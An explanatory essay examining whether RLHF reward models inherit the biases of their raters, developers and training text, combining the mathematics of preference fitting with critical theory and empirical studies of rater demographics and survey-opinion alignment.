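# Whether learned reward signals inherit the biases of their sources

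## What is a learned reward, and what would it mean for it to inherit a bias?

A learned reward is a score for behaviour that is derived from examples of judgment rather than from a formula written by a programmer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, use learned rewards to shape how a model answers once it can write fluently. They collect judgments about which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model until it tends to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

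*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method is attractive because people are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at spelling out what makes it acceptable. But the judgments come from particular people, including hired workers, the developer's staff and members of the public who use the product. Critics argue that a reward built from such judgments must reproduce the power relations among the people who supplied them. Testing that claim requires a clear definition of "reproduce", which in turn requires some understanding of how learned rewards work.

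### From pairs of answers to a trained model

Developers start with a base model, a language model that has learned to predict text from a very large collection of it. They have usually also tuned it on example dialogues. The base model can produce many different answers to a prompt such as "explain what a mortgage is". A rater, a person paid to judge answers, reads two of them and picks the better one. The records of these choices are the preference data. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), the developer then combines the judgments wherever several raters saw the same answers, fits a reward model that can score any answer, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model trained in this last stage is called the policy.

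A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r(y) for an answer y. Raters never supply such numbers, only choices, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose answer A scores 1.4 and answer B scores 1.0. The difference is 0.4, and σ(0.4) is about 0.60, so the formula gives a 60 per cent chance that a rater prefers A. Scores of 11.4 and 11.0 would give the same 60 per cent, since only the difference matters. A difference of 2 would give 88 per cent.

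Fitting the reward model reverses this process, inferring scores from choices. For each recorded choice, the developer computes a penalty (the loss), which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and grows as it falls behind. Training adjusts the scores to make the average penalty as small as possible. If six in ten raters choose A, the average penalty is 0.693 when the two answers score the same and 0.927 when A is two points ahead. It is lowest, at 0.673, when A is about 0.4 points ahead, because the predicted split then matches the raters' actual split.

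There is something slightly odd about this. A 60–40 split could come from ten raters who each found the choice close, or from six who firmly prefer A and four who firmly prefer B, and the fitted gap is 0.4 either way. Halpern and colleagues note that the usual reading treats the conflict as noise around a standard that everyone shares. Where raters really do disagree, they argue, fitting a reward is a way of aggregating preferences, whether or not the developer thinks of it like that. (With many candidate answers, an idealised fit ranks them by Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers an answer to a random rival.)

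The reward model also has to extrapolate well beyond its data. Halpern and colleagues list three extrapolations: from the answers raters saw to new answers, from the developer's selection of prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to a wider population. Each can introduce a leaning that no rater expressed or lose one that raters did express.

Then comes the policy. The developer sets it two competing aims, to score highly and to stay close to the base model. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If training reaches the best possible compromise, the trained policy has an exact form:

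π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β r(y))

Here π_base(y) is the probability that the base model gives answer y, and the sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add to one". The number β is the strength of optimisation. (Many other papers use β for the weight on staying close to the base model, in which case a large β means weak optimisation.)

A and B are again 0.4 apart in reward. If the base model gives them equally often, then when the policy gives one of the two, it gives A 60 per cent of the time at β = 1, 88 per cent at β = 5 and 98 per cent at β = 10. A mild majority among the raters becomes near-unanimity in the policy's output, even though the raters have made no new judgments. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward can grow large in the policy in this way.

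The policy also depends on the base model's tendencies. If the base model gives B nine times as often as A, the policy still gives A only 14 per cent of the time at β = 1 and a little under half the time at β = 5. So a tendency in the base model can persist in the policy even when the reward favours the opposite, and a perfectly neutral reward would leave it unchanged.

Some developers do without a separate reward model. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five large developers have published about their training, found that Meta and Alibaba had turned to direct preference optimisation for later versions of their Llama and Qwen models. This method trains the policy directly on the preference data. Taking logarithms in the formula above shows that the resulting policy still implies a reward, log(π*(y)/π_base(y))/β plus a constant for each prompt, so the question of inheritance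 still applies.

### Where each source enters

Raters influence a learned reward through their choices, and early projects had few raters. Chalkidis reports that OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and that 53 per cent of them lived in Southeast Asia and 17 per cent in the United States.

Developers influence nearly everything else. They choose the base model and the prompts, and set β. Coyne adds four groups of decisions about the raters: whom to hire, what to ask them, how to check their work, and how to combine their judgments when they disagree.

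Users' requests can serve as prompts, and their reactions can serve as judgments. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from people using OpenAI's own service. Anthropic first trained its early reward models on comparisons from sites including Stack Exchange and Reddit, using upvotes to determine which answer was better. Those voters were using somebody else's website and did not know they were training a language model, so they are a rather different source from a customer who presses a thumbs-up button.

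The text that the base model learned from influences both the policy and the reward, though it is easy to overlook because nobody in it is judging anything. It influences the policy through π_base, and the reward because developers mostly build the reward model from an existing language model too, so its scores start from whatever associations that model already has.

### How much of the reward still comes from people?

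Early projects used roughly 50,000 to 200,000 human comparisons, and Meta collected about 1.4 million for Llama 2 in 2023. Since then, developers have found substitutes. One is an AI judge, a language model that compares answers in place of a human rater, usually following written principles. Another is a rubric, which divides quality into separate criteria for scoring. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer directly. Little of the reward is then learned, and the score depends on whoever wrote the check. Meta acknowledged in its 2024 report on Llama 3 that models had generated most of its training data.

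These substitutes do not necessarily remove the human judgments. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a system to write a separate rubric for each research question. The main training signal was still people's choices between pairs of reports, supplemented by a format check and a language model's quality ratings. The human comparisons shaped the rubric instead of scoring the answers directly. This was an academic experiment, so it is weak evidence about what the large laboratories do in production.

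The laboratories' actual practice is hard to establish. Coyne (2026) still calls RLHF the dominant way of training on human preferences, but those preferences could be a shrinking part of training as a whole. Chalkidis found that OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain in their documentation for GPT-5 and Claude 4 whether or how they use human-collected data. Anthropic does mention outside platforms that manage data workers for it, and for Claude 3 it listed choosing preferred outputs among the workers' tasks, but it gives no quantities. Chalkidis's survey runs only to September 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models it describes.

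*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the transparency of 13 companies on 100 indicators, 12 of which concern how a company acquires its data. These 12 include the instructions it gives to the people who produce data, what it pays them, where they live, and whether it trains on data from its own users. The average company met 31 per cent of the 12. IBM met all of them, Google 33 per cent, Anthropic 25 per cent, OpenAI 8 per cent (a single indicator) and xAI none. The average score over all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Companies disclosed less, but they also faced a harder test, because 55 of the indicators were new and the team had made several others stricter. The index also covers human-made data of every kind, so a company could in principle do well on it and still reveal little about its comparisons.

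Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil-society groups, also reported in 2026 that model providers had published no research on the risks of worker abuse and labour sourcing. It rated their sharing of user feedback as "moderate". Outsiders therefore cannot say what share of a current model's reward comes from human comparisons, or who made those comparisons.

### Three meanings of "bias"

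People who call a reward biased may have quite different complaints in mind.

One complaint is that the raters are unlike the people whom the system will affect. For example, forty contractors, three quarters of them under 35, do not represent a chatbot's users worldwide. Another is that the reward departs from what the raters themselves prefer. Raters might choose longer answers only because these happened to contain more information, and the reward model might then give high scores to length itself. The third is that the reward systematically disadvantages some social group, for example by scoring the same medical advice lower when the writer uses a minority dialect.

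A reward can be unfair even if it accurately reproduces the judgments of a representative panel. If most of the population looks down on the dialect, such a panel will too, and the reward will score the dialect lower. A less accurate reward might even be fairer than the raters, if training happened to miss their prejudice. A developer who responds to a charge of unfairness by recruiting more widely may therefore make the panel more representative without making the reward fairer.

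Coyne's main distinction is between the roles raters can play, which determine whether an unrepresentative sample is a fault. If raters merely extend the developer's own judgment to more cases, the developer should hire people who agree with it, and they need not resemble the public. If raters serve as evidence about facts, expertise matters more than representativeness. A skewed panel becomes a serious problem when the raters stand in for the views of a community, or when they have some authority to decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects. Coyne finds that developers rarely make clear which of these roles they intend.

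Group disadvantage is closest to what the critics have in mind, but the other two often explain why it does or doesn't arise.

### Inheritance as a counterfactual

A reward inherits a bias from a source if changing the bias in the source, with everything else held fixed, would change the bias in the reward in the same direction. A reward can have a bias similar to its source's without having inherited it.

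Suppose a developer trains a reward model twice from the same base model, using the same prompts and pairs of answers. Each pair gives the same content in standard English and in a dialect. The raters for the first run choose standard English 60 per cent of the time, while a different group for the second run splits evenly. The invented figures below show how often a rater would prefer standard English according to each run's fitted scores.

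| Outcome | Raters at 60% | Raters at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited in full | 60% | 50% |
| Inherited but weakened | 54% | 50% |
| Inherited and exaggerated | 75% | 50% |
| Reversed | 42% | 50% |
| Independent origin | 60% | 60% |
| Partly inherited, partly independent | 60% | 56% |

An auditor who examines a finished system sees only the middle column, where full inheritance, independent origin and the mixed case all show 60 per cent, exactly matching the raters. The three cases differ only in the second run. The difference matters in practice because replacing all the raters would remove a fully inherited bias but would have no effect on one with an independent origin.

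Such coincidences are plausible because the raters and the people who wrote the base model's text live in overlapping societies. A prejudice common in those societies can reach the reward through the text even if the raters' choices contribute nothing. Screening produces another kind of resemblance. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT raters partly for their agreement with its researchers, as Chalkidis records. A reward that matches such raters also matches the researchers, and replacing the raters with others who passed the same screening might not change it. In that case, it makes more sense to say that the reward inherited the bias from the developer, through the raters.

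A lack of resemblance doesn't rule out inheritance either. If the base model favours the dialect, the reward could come out at 50 per cent with the prejudiced raters and 40 per cent with the even-handed ones. The reward trained on the prejudiced raters would then look neutral even though it had fully inherited their prejudice.

The reward and the policy also need separate tests. A reward that inherits the 60 per cent exactly can still yield a policy that writes standard English 88 per cent of the time, if β is 5 and the base model writes it half the time. The developer's choice of β then causes the policy to exaggerate the bias in the reward.

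Holding everything else fixed is hard, because raters who differ in their view of a dialect probably also differ in age, schooling and how carefully they read, and any of these could change the reward. Researchers get a cleaner comparison if they keep the same answer pairs and change only the judgments at issue, for instance by reversing a known share of them. They also need several training runs for each condition, because two runs on identical data can differ by chance. Outsiders mostly cannot run such experiments on commercial models. Of the six model families that Chalkidis surveyed, only Anthropic's had published preference data, about 160,000 comparisons from 2022. Experiments on inheritance therefore have to rely largely on open models and on reward models that researchers train themselves.

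## Why does critical theory expect human feedback to carry relations of power?

A counterfactual test can show whether a reward inherited a bias, but critical theorists think they have a reason to expect one before any test is run. Critical theory is a family of social theories whose authors study domination to help end it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), the name refers narrowly to the Frankfurt School, a loose tradition that grew up around a research institute in Frankfurt from the 1930s, and more broadly to feminist, anti-racist and postcolonial theories with similar aims. The founders wrote long before anyone trained a reward model, so applying their ideas to RLHF requires some reconstruction.

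### Choices as data, and choices with a history

Max Horkheimer's *Traditional and Critical Theory* (1937) drew the distinction between the two kinds of theory that still defines the school. In traditional theory, as he describes it, scientists derive propositions from general principles and compare them with observable facts, using the same concepts for inanimate and living nature. The English summary of the German original, *Traditionelle und kritische Theorie*, adds that such science treats interests and purposes as given facts outside it. Horkheimer accepted empirical research itself, but he objected that these scientists ignore the social conditions that produced their data and questions, and so help to sustain the arrangements they describe.

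Fitting a reward model is an almost pure example of traditional theory. The developer treats the raters' choices as facts, fits scores to them, and checks whether the scores predict further choices. If raters pick standard English over a dialect 60 per cent of the time, a reward model that predicts that rate counts as a success. Horkheimer would have asked how the raters came to prefer standard English, who put the question to them, and whose purposes the answer serves, none of which the loss function measures.

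### Ideology

Critical theorists answer this largely with the concept of ideology, meaning beliefs or values that help keep a relation of domination in place, often without their holders knowing it. Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, traces the idea to radicals such as William Benbow, who argued in 1832 that the people had both the power to free themselves and an interest in doing so. If so, only ignorance of their own strength could explain why they put up with their rulers. Marx took over this problem, but *Marx and the Missing Theory of Ideology* finds three different accounts in his writings, none of them worked out in detail.

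Most later discussion relies on the philosopher Raymond Geuss's distinction between three ways in which a belief can be ideological. The belief that poor people are poor because they don't try hard enough, for example, could be ideological in its content, because it is false or presents one group's interest as everybody's. It could be ideological in its function, because it discourages low-paid people from asking for more. Or it could be ideological in its origin, because people picked it up from unequal conditions without noticing how. A belief can be ideological in one of these ways but not another, since a true belief may also help to keep people subordinate.

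Each of them calls for a different investigation of a reward. A researcher criticising its content would check whether it gives high scores to false or one-sided answers. Criticising its function would require finding out how the answers affect their readers, which no study of the reward alone can establish. Inheritance, in the counterfactual sense, concerns only origin. A reward could therefore be ideological without inheriting anything from its raters, if the belief came from the base model's training text. It could also inherit a leaning that subjects nobody to domination, such as a taste for British spelling.

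### How power enters a judgment

Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the school's second generation, traced the problem to communication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that people who argue with one another unavoidably make idealised assumptions about the discussion, for example that the better argument will win. Actual discussions fall short of these assumptions, but anyone can use them as a standard to show how interests, power or ideology have distorted a particular exchange.

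By that standard, a pairwise comparison is a very poor conversation. The rater submits only A or B, so the record is the same whether they chose A because it is right or because a supervisor rejected their last choice of something like B. Some projects also collect written reasons, but the Bradley–Terry loss does not use them. The rater also has no way to dispute the question.

Michel Foucault doubted that people have an undistorted judgment that better conditions would reveal. He used the term "power-knowledge" for the idea that institutions which examine people also create the categories through which those people understand themselves and others understand them. One example in *Discipline and Punish* (1975) is the examination, which ranks pupils and also trains them to be people whom teachers can rank. A rater who passes a qualifying test and then works to an agreement target may similarly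 learn what "helpful" means. A follower of Habermas would give raters room to object and explain, whereas a follower of Foucault would expect this improved procedure to shape their judgments too. If Foucault is right, some of what looks like the raters' outlook is really the developer's, and hiring different people for the same job would not remove it.

### Power that the preference data do not show

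Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), distinguished three dimensions of power. People exercise power when they win decisions over open opposition, when they set the agenda so that a grievance never comes up for decision, and when they shape what others want so that no grievance arises. He drew on Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago acted against pollution in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. The company hardly needed to campaign because its reputation was enough to keep the subject off the agenda, so someone who only counted the winners of council votes would have missed its power completely.

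Preference data also show who wins decisions but very little about who sets the agenda. If seven raters pick A and three pick B, the record shows who lost, provided the developer keeps individual judgments. But suppose both answers to a question about unemployment benefit talk down to the claimant. A rater who objects to both must still pick one. Only the difference between two scores matters in the Bradley–Terry model, so the fitted scores cannot express the judgment that both answers are unacceptable.

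Shaping wants is harder still to detect, because the record then looks like sincere agreement. Philosophers discuss this in terms of adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster modeled them on the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. For Elster, the change must happen without the fox's awareness, so someone who deliberately trains themselves to want less, as the Stoics recommended, has not adapted in this sense.

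Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala, where women did heavy work for less pay than men and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma did not protest because she accepted this as the way things were. As a rater, she might compare two answers to a question about unequal pay, one advising patience and the other explaining how to complain. If she preferred the first, the reward model would learn to score patience higher. A critical theorist would say the problem is that the model has represented her preference accurately.

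One objection is that discounting Jayamma's choice is paternalistic. She may know that women who complain lose their jobs, in which case her choice is prudent and an outsider who discounts it is being insulting. In principle, one can tell prudence from adaptation by asking what she would want if complaining were safe. A prudent person would change her answer at once, while a person whose wants have adapted would probably stay with patience and might change only after some experience of better options. Critical theorists do not have to suppose that adaptation is complete. Geuss called a society of slaves content with their chains a nightmare, not a realistic picture of any society now possible.

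Few developers ask such questions. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich (IEAI, 2026) observes that most widely deployed systems are built on the assumption that following people's preferences means following their values, although research distinguishes several types of preference, which reflect people's needs to different degrees.

### What writers on AI have taken from this

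Some philosophers class all of AI ethics as a critical theory. They argue that its usual principles, such as transparency and fairness, are ultimately about who has power over whom. This claim concerns the aims of the discipline and doesn't explain how a reward signal comes to favour some people over others.

Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, come much closer to explaining how power relations enter human feedback. Drawing on earlier research on data workers, they argue that raters, wherever they live, have an incentive to submit the ratings they expect their largely American or Western employers to want. They add that even raters who follow their own preferences are unrepresentative, because only people with the right skills, equipment and opportunity get the work.

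If raters are guessing what the employer wants, the bias comes from the developer, and replacing them with others who need the money just as badly would change very little. New raters might change the reward a good deal if the bias comes from who gets the job. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues expect both routes to favour the values of "hegemonic" groups, whose outlook is treated as normal, and they worry that users elsewhere will absorb these values without being forced to. Lukes would have recognised this as shaping what people want. But the paper relies on theory and earlier literature, and it doesn't measure a reward or its effect on users.

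*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives figures on how researchers treat values, but not on rewards. It examines how common the "preferentist" approach is, a term from *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) for treating preferences as an adequate representation of human values. The team collected 576 papers that cited any of four influential papers on training with human feedback between 2016 and 2024, and read the 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment. Of these, 79 per cent did not define or describe values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91 per cent named no particular group whose values the system should follow. An exception was OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which stated that its method followed the preferences of a specific group, mostly its raters and researchers.

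These percentages are less reliable than they look. Two members of the team read each paper, and they agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether it defined value. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22 for that question. It was 0.47 for the question about preferences, so the 82 per cent is more reliable. The paper reports average agreement of around 85 per cent, but the fifteen items in its table average about 70. It also reports that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, and that 77 per cent of the papers with human raters did not. These figures can't both be right, because if 29 papers were the remaining 23 per cent, there would be about 126 papers with human raters, which is more than 94.

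Still, the broad finding is credible, and it fits Horkheimer's charge that scientists treat purposes as given. It also gives some support to his worry that they miss the social context, since few of the researchers asked whose preferences they were using. But it can't show which biases any reward inherited, because a research group that never defines "values" may still train a reward whose leanings come entirely from the base model.

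### The argument in four steps

The critics seldom set out their reasoning in full. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. People form their judgments within social relations, many of which are unequal.
2. The people who produce a reward have unequal roles: developers choose the questions and set the pay, raters answer, and most of the people affected do neither.
3. Training preserves what the judgments contain.
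4. Therefore the reward reproduces the inequality.

Premise 1 is hard to deny only because it is such a weak claim. People also learn arithmetic within unequal social relations, but they still learn that seven times eight is 56. For the argument to work, raters' judgments on the prompts in question must lean towards the more powerful party. That may well be true for questions about pay or dialect, but it is much less plausible for questions about sorting a list in Python.

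Premise 2 describes how the work is organised, but on its own it does not establish the direction of the result. A developer can use its position to favour its own outlook or to hire raters from groups that others ignore.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3, an empirical claim about learning that neither implies nor follows from any claim about capitalism or colonialism. If everything else about the training is held fixed, raters affect the reward only through their recorded choices, so a prejudice that changes none of those choices cannot change the reward. For example, if every pair in the data consists of two answers in standard English, raters who despise a dialect and raters who speak it at home may well make the same choices and so, apart from chance differences, produce the same reward.

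Even when the prejudice changes some choices, training may weaken, exaggerate or reverse it. Researchers can find out which of these happens through experiments, but not from a theory of society.

Some critics skip this step. In *Propaganda is All You Need*, Kronlund-Drouault (2024) reasons that because AI companies are capitalist corporations, it "seems obvious" that they would align their models with their class interests. He suggests that most large models express the "dominant ideology". In one of his experiments, training the small model GPT-2 on Trotskyist texts changed the distances between certain hand-picked words, such as "communism" and "authoritarianism", in the model's internal representation. This is some evidence that training text affects a model, which few people doubt, but it doesn't establish whose interests a commercial model serves. He also concedes that the simple class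 account fails to explain political conflicts over gender.

Michael Rosen objected in *On Voluntary Servitude* (1996) that theorists of ideology could not convincingly explain how societies produce the false beliefs they supposedly need. Critics of RLHF can point to the training process as a candidate mechanism. Unlike a historian of capitalism, they can also test it by rerunning the training with different feedback.

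The premises also fall short of the conclusion because premise 2 is about inequality between the people who make the reward, while the conclusion is mostly about inequality between the people the trained system affects. An underpaid proofreader can still correct spelling well. Similarly, a reward could be fair or unfair to poor users whether its raters were treated well or badly. Exploiting raters is wrong in either case, and critics can object to it without a theory of biased rewards.

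### Does the argument commit the genetic fallacy?

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of its merits. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure after dozing off and seeing a snake seize its own tail. The dream is a poor reason to reject the structure, since chemists could test it. Likewise, a reward is not wrong just because poorly paid workers produced it under a Western company's instructions.

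McCarney (1980), in *The Real World of Ideology*, offers critical theorists one way to avoid the fallacy. He reads Marx as defining ideology by the class interests it serves, whether or not those interests produced it. Critics who adopt this reading don't need to argue from origins. They must instead show how the reward's outputs actually serve the powerful, which is hard to do and doesn't address whether the reward inherits the biases of its sources.

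A better reply is that facts about a judgment's origin can take away its support without showing that it is false. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may happen to be correct, but its reading is no evidence about the temperature, because it would be the same on a freezing day. Similarly, a rater who always picks what the employer seems to want may choose correctly, but the choice is no evidence of which answer is better. Buchanan and Levinson, in *Theories of Ideology*, describe one kind of ideology critique in roughly these terms, as criticism of the processes by which people form and spread beliefs. Facts about origin are therefore a reason to check the reward against something else, and that check determines whether the reward is right.

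Critical theorists have their own reason to accept this more modest conclusion. Karen Ng (2015), in *Ideology Critique from Hegel and Marx to Critical Theory*, stresses that ideology critique belongs to the society it criticises. University philosophers, like raters, formed their judgments within unequal social relations. If an unequal origin were enough to discredit a judgment, it would discredit the philosophers' judgments too. Critical theorists therefore need a test that separates distorted judgments from sound ones by looking at more than their origin.

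It is not a genetic fallacy to say that a reward inherited a bias, because this is a claim about what caused the bias. The fallacy would be to conclude, without further argument, that a judgment is mistaken because the raters' leaning caused it.

### Two predictions about low-paid raters

The arguments from critical theory so far seem to suggest that low-paid raters will pass on the outlook of the powerful, either because they fear for their pay or because their wants have adapted to their circumstances. Standpoint theory, a neighbouring tradition, suggests nearly the opposite. Its proponents, most of them feminist philosophers, argue that people in subordinate positions can see aspects of society that their superiors miss. A domestic servant has to understand her employer's household to keep her job, but her employer doesn't need to understand hers. Sandra Harding argued that research that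 starts from marginalised lives can be more objective, because it reveals assumptions that the dominant group shares and therefore never notices. Donna Haraway, in *Situated Knowledges* (1988), agreed that there are good reasons to prefer the view from below, but warned against romanticising it.

Standpoint theory implies that low-paid raters would be a valuable source of feedback for RLHF. They should catch faults that well-off graduates would overlook, and hiring more of them should improve the reward. But a critical theorist who uses ideology to explain why these raters agree with the company, and standpoint to explain why they disagree, has not predicted which will happen.

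The two traditions can be partly reconciled. Standpoint theorists generally hold that people achieve a standpoint by reflecting together on their situation, and that being poor is not enough to give them one. Raters who work alone at home and never meet might therefore lack a standpoint, while raters who compare notes or belong to a union might have one, which would at least be a definite prediction. It also helps to separate what raters notice from what they submit. A rater might see that an answer is harmful to people like herself and still approve it because she wants to be paid.

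The expectations below can all fail, and they fail on different evidence.

| Expectation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters defer to the employer | The same raters choose differently when they answer anonymously and their pay is guaranteed | Their choices stay the same |
| Raters' wants have adapted to narrow options | Choices survive the removal of pressure but change after raters gain experience of wider options | Wider options make no difference |
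| Low-paid raters see more | They privately notice faults that better-off raters miss, above all after discussion with one another | Better-off raters notice just as many, with or without discussion |
| Training preserves the judgments | The reward's leaning moves in the same direction when researchers change the leaning in the choices | The reward stays where it was or moves the other way |

The test of adaptation is the weakest, because if the raters' preferences don't change, a determined critic can always reply that they needed more time or better options. A study would have to fix the time and the options in advance. A critic who treats every unchanged preference as proof of deeper adaptation is no longer relying on evidence.

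Testing the claim that low-paid raters see more than better-paid ones requires a standard that comes from neither group. A study could reasonably start with factual mistakes that have consequences for poorer people. For example, a researcher could show both groups an answer that wrongly tells an agency worker she has no legal right to sick pay, and count how many raters in each group object. The standard would be the law in her country. The groups would need similar schooling and the same working language, or the comparison would partly measure those differences. Many of the disputes that interest critical theorists, such as whether an answer is condescending, have no independent standard, so a study of them could show only that the groups disagree.

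## Do the raters' own views and backgrounds show up in the reward?

Tracing a reward's leanings to its raters requires knowing who the raters were, and for some early systems this is roughly known. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports an anonymous, voluntary survey of the raters who worked on InstructGPT. Of about 40 raters, 19 replied, and 53 per cent of those, or about ten people, identified as Southeast Asian. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of raters for an earlier OpenAI project. The 21 who replied were more likely to be White and American than the InstructGPT respondents. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the raters for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke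 English as their first language, and 81 per cent were White.

There was no typical rater, so if rewards reliably took on the raters' outlooks, InstructGPT and Sparrow should have leaned in different directions. But the two companies also used different base models, prompts and instructions, so comparing the finished systems would not show whether the raters' outlooks had shaped the rewards.

Developers have since disclosed less about their raters. Chalkidis found no further information about raters for GPT-4 or the work that followed it. Researchers can measure what a recent reward favours, but they usually can't compare it with its raters, so they compare it with groups of the general public instead. A resemblance to those groups is weaker evidence of inheritance than a resemblance to the raters would be.

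### Do people with different backgrounds judge differently?

Raters' views and backgrounds clearly show up in the reward on some questions. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues asked people about their beliefs and had them rate how toxic short posts were. Those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Something else, such as age, could influence both the attitudes and the labels, but labelling a few posts probably didn't produce the attitudes.

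*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is a better source than toxicity labels because it contains preference data. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, filled in a detailed survey about themselves and then talked to language models about their values, something controversial, or whatever they liked. At the start of each conversation, they rated up to four answers to their own prompt on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset links each of its 68,371 ratings to a profile of the person who gave it. The British and American samples matched the census, but the participants as a whole were disproportionately White, Western and English-speaking.

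Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used the survey to compare what different groups said they wanted from a language model. The clearest differences were by religion, location and ethnicity. Black and African participants, for instance, gave higher scores to creativity, diversity and personalisation. Some of these differences could come from how people use a rating scale, since a group that gives everything high scores will differ from the others even if it prefers the same answers. But Li and colleagues also found variation in what participants said about the particular models they had rated.

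When groups of raters differ even moderately, the makeup of the panel can decide which model wins a comparison. Suppose one group prefers model X to model Y 60 per cent of the time and another group does so 30 per cent of the time. X wins with 54 per cent if the first group makes up four fifths of the panel, but loses with 45 per cent if the groups are equal in size.

### Which members of the public do reward models resemble?

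Differences among raters may not survive training. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven trained, open reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. The surveys record how people in 60 groups answered, defined by traits such as age, income, region and party.

Elle gave each reward model a question together with one of its possible answers, recorded the score, and repeated this for every answer. A standard formula then turned the scores into percentages:

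share of answer c = exp(r(c)) / sum of exp(r) over all the answers

A policy would produce these shares at an optimisation strength of β = 1 if its base model gave every answer equally often. Elle compared them with each group's actual answers using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far responses would have to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. After rescaling, 1 means a perfect match and 0 the worst possible match.

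How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. In a parallel test on PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was fairly similar across models, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.67 between orderings (1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation). The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes under $30,000 relatively well, but matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views poorly.

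The consistency was uneven, with high correlations among income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.8), but lower ones among education groups (0.42) and ethnic groups (0.3). The finding about education, the most surprising one, is therefore among the less stable.

It also can't be traced to the raters, since Elle had no data on who they were. Three of the seven models came from a single project, OpenAssistant, so their agreement is not very surprising. But the Starling reward model was trained on AI feedback, and Elle reports similar group rankings for all seven. If models trained on such different feedback rank the groups similarly, the cause is more likely something they share, which could be a leaning common to most raters or the text used to train the base models. It could also be the way Elle measured them.

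The measurement may be misleading. If a reward model's scores for the possible answers are close together, the formula gives every answer a similar share. That even spread will resemble whichever group is most divided, whatever the raters thought. People with strong political or religious commitments may well agree more among themselves, and they would then match poorly for that reason alone. One could check this by ranking the 60 groups against a hypothetical reward model that gives every answer the same score. If the ordering came out much the same, the original ranking would be weak evidence of anyone's influence on the reward.

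### Why did an earlier study find nearly the opposite?

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) had already used these surveys on nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, some of them base models and others trained on human feedback. The feedback-trained models leaned towards the views of liberal, educated Americans, whereas Elle's reward models best matched less educated Southerners.

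The simplest explanation is that the two studies tested different systems, with different raters and base models. Santurkar and colleagues also tested language models. Developers had tuned some of these on example answers written by people, which can shift a model's opinions without any reward. A model trained on a reward also keeps some of its base model's tendencies.

Another explanation is that the same reward can match different groups' answers depending on how strongly the developer optimises for it. Suppose a survey question has four ordered answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and a reward model scores them 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. A divided group splits 30, 27, 23 and 20 per cent among the answers, and a united group splits 80, 15, 4 and 1 per cent. If the base model gives each answer equally often, the policy's share of each answer is proportional to exp(β r), where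 r is the answer's score and a larger β means stronger optimisation. Elle's measure of the match then gives the following values.

| Optimisation | Share of each answer (%) | Match with divided group | Match with united group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (β = 1, as in Elle's formula) | 33, 27, 22, 18 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Strong (β = 10) | 86, 12, 2, 0 | 0.61 | 0.97 |

If educated liberals answer these surveys more uniformly than less educated Southerners do, both findings could be true of a single system. The reward, read directly, would resemble the more divided Southerners, while the policy after strong optimisation would resemble the more united liberals, even though neither the raters nor the reward had changed. This is only a possibility, and differences between the systems may explain the contrast equally well. But because it is possible, the two results don't refute each other, and neither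 shows that the raters are the cause.

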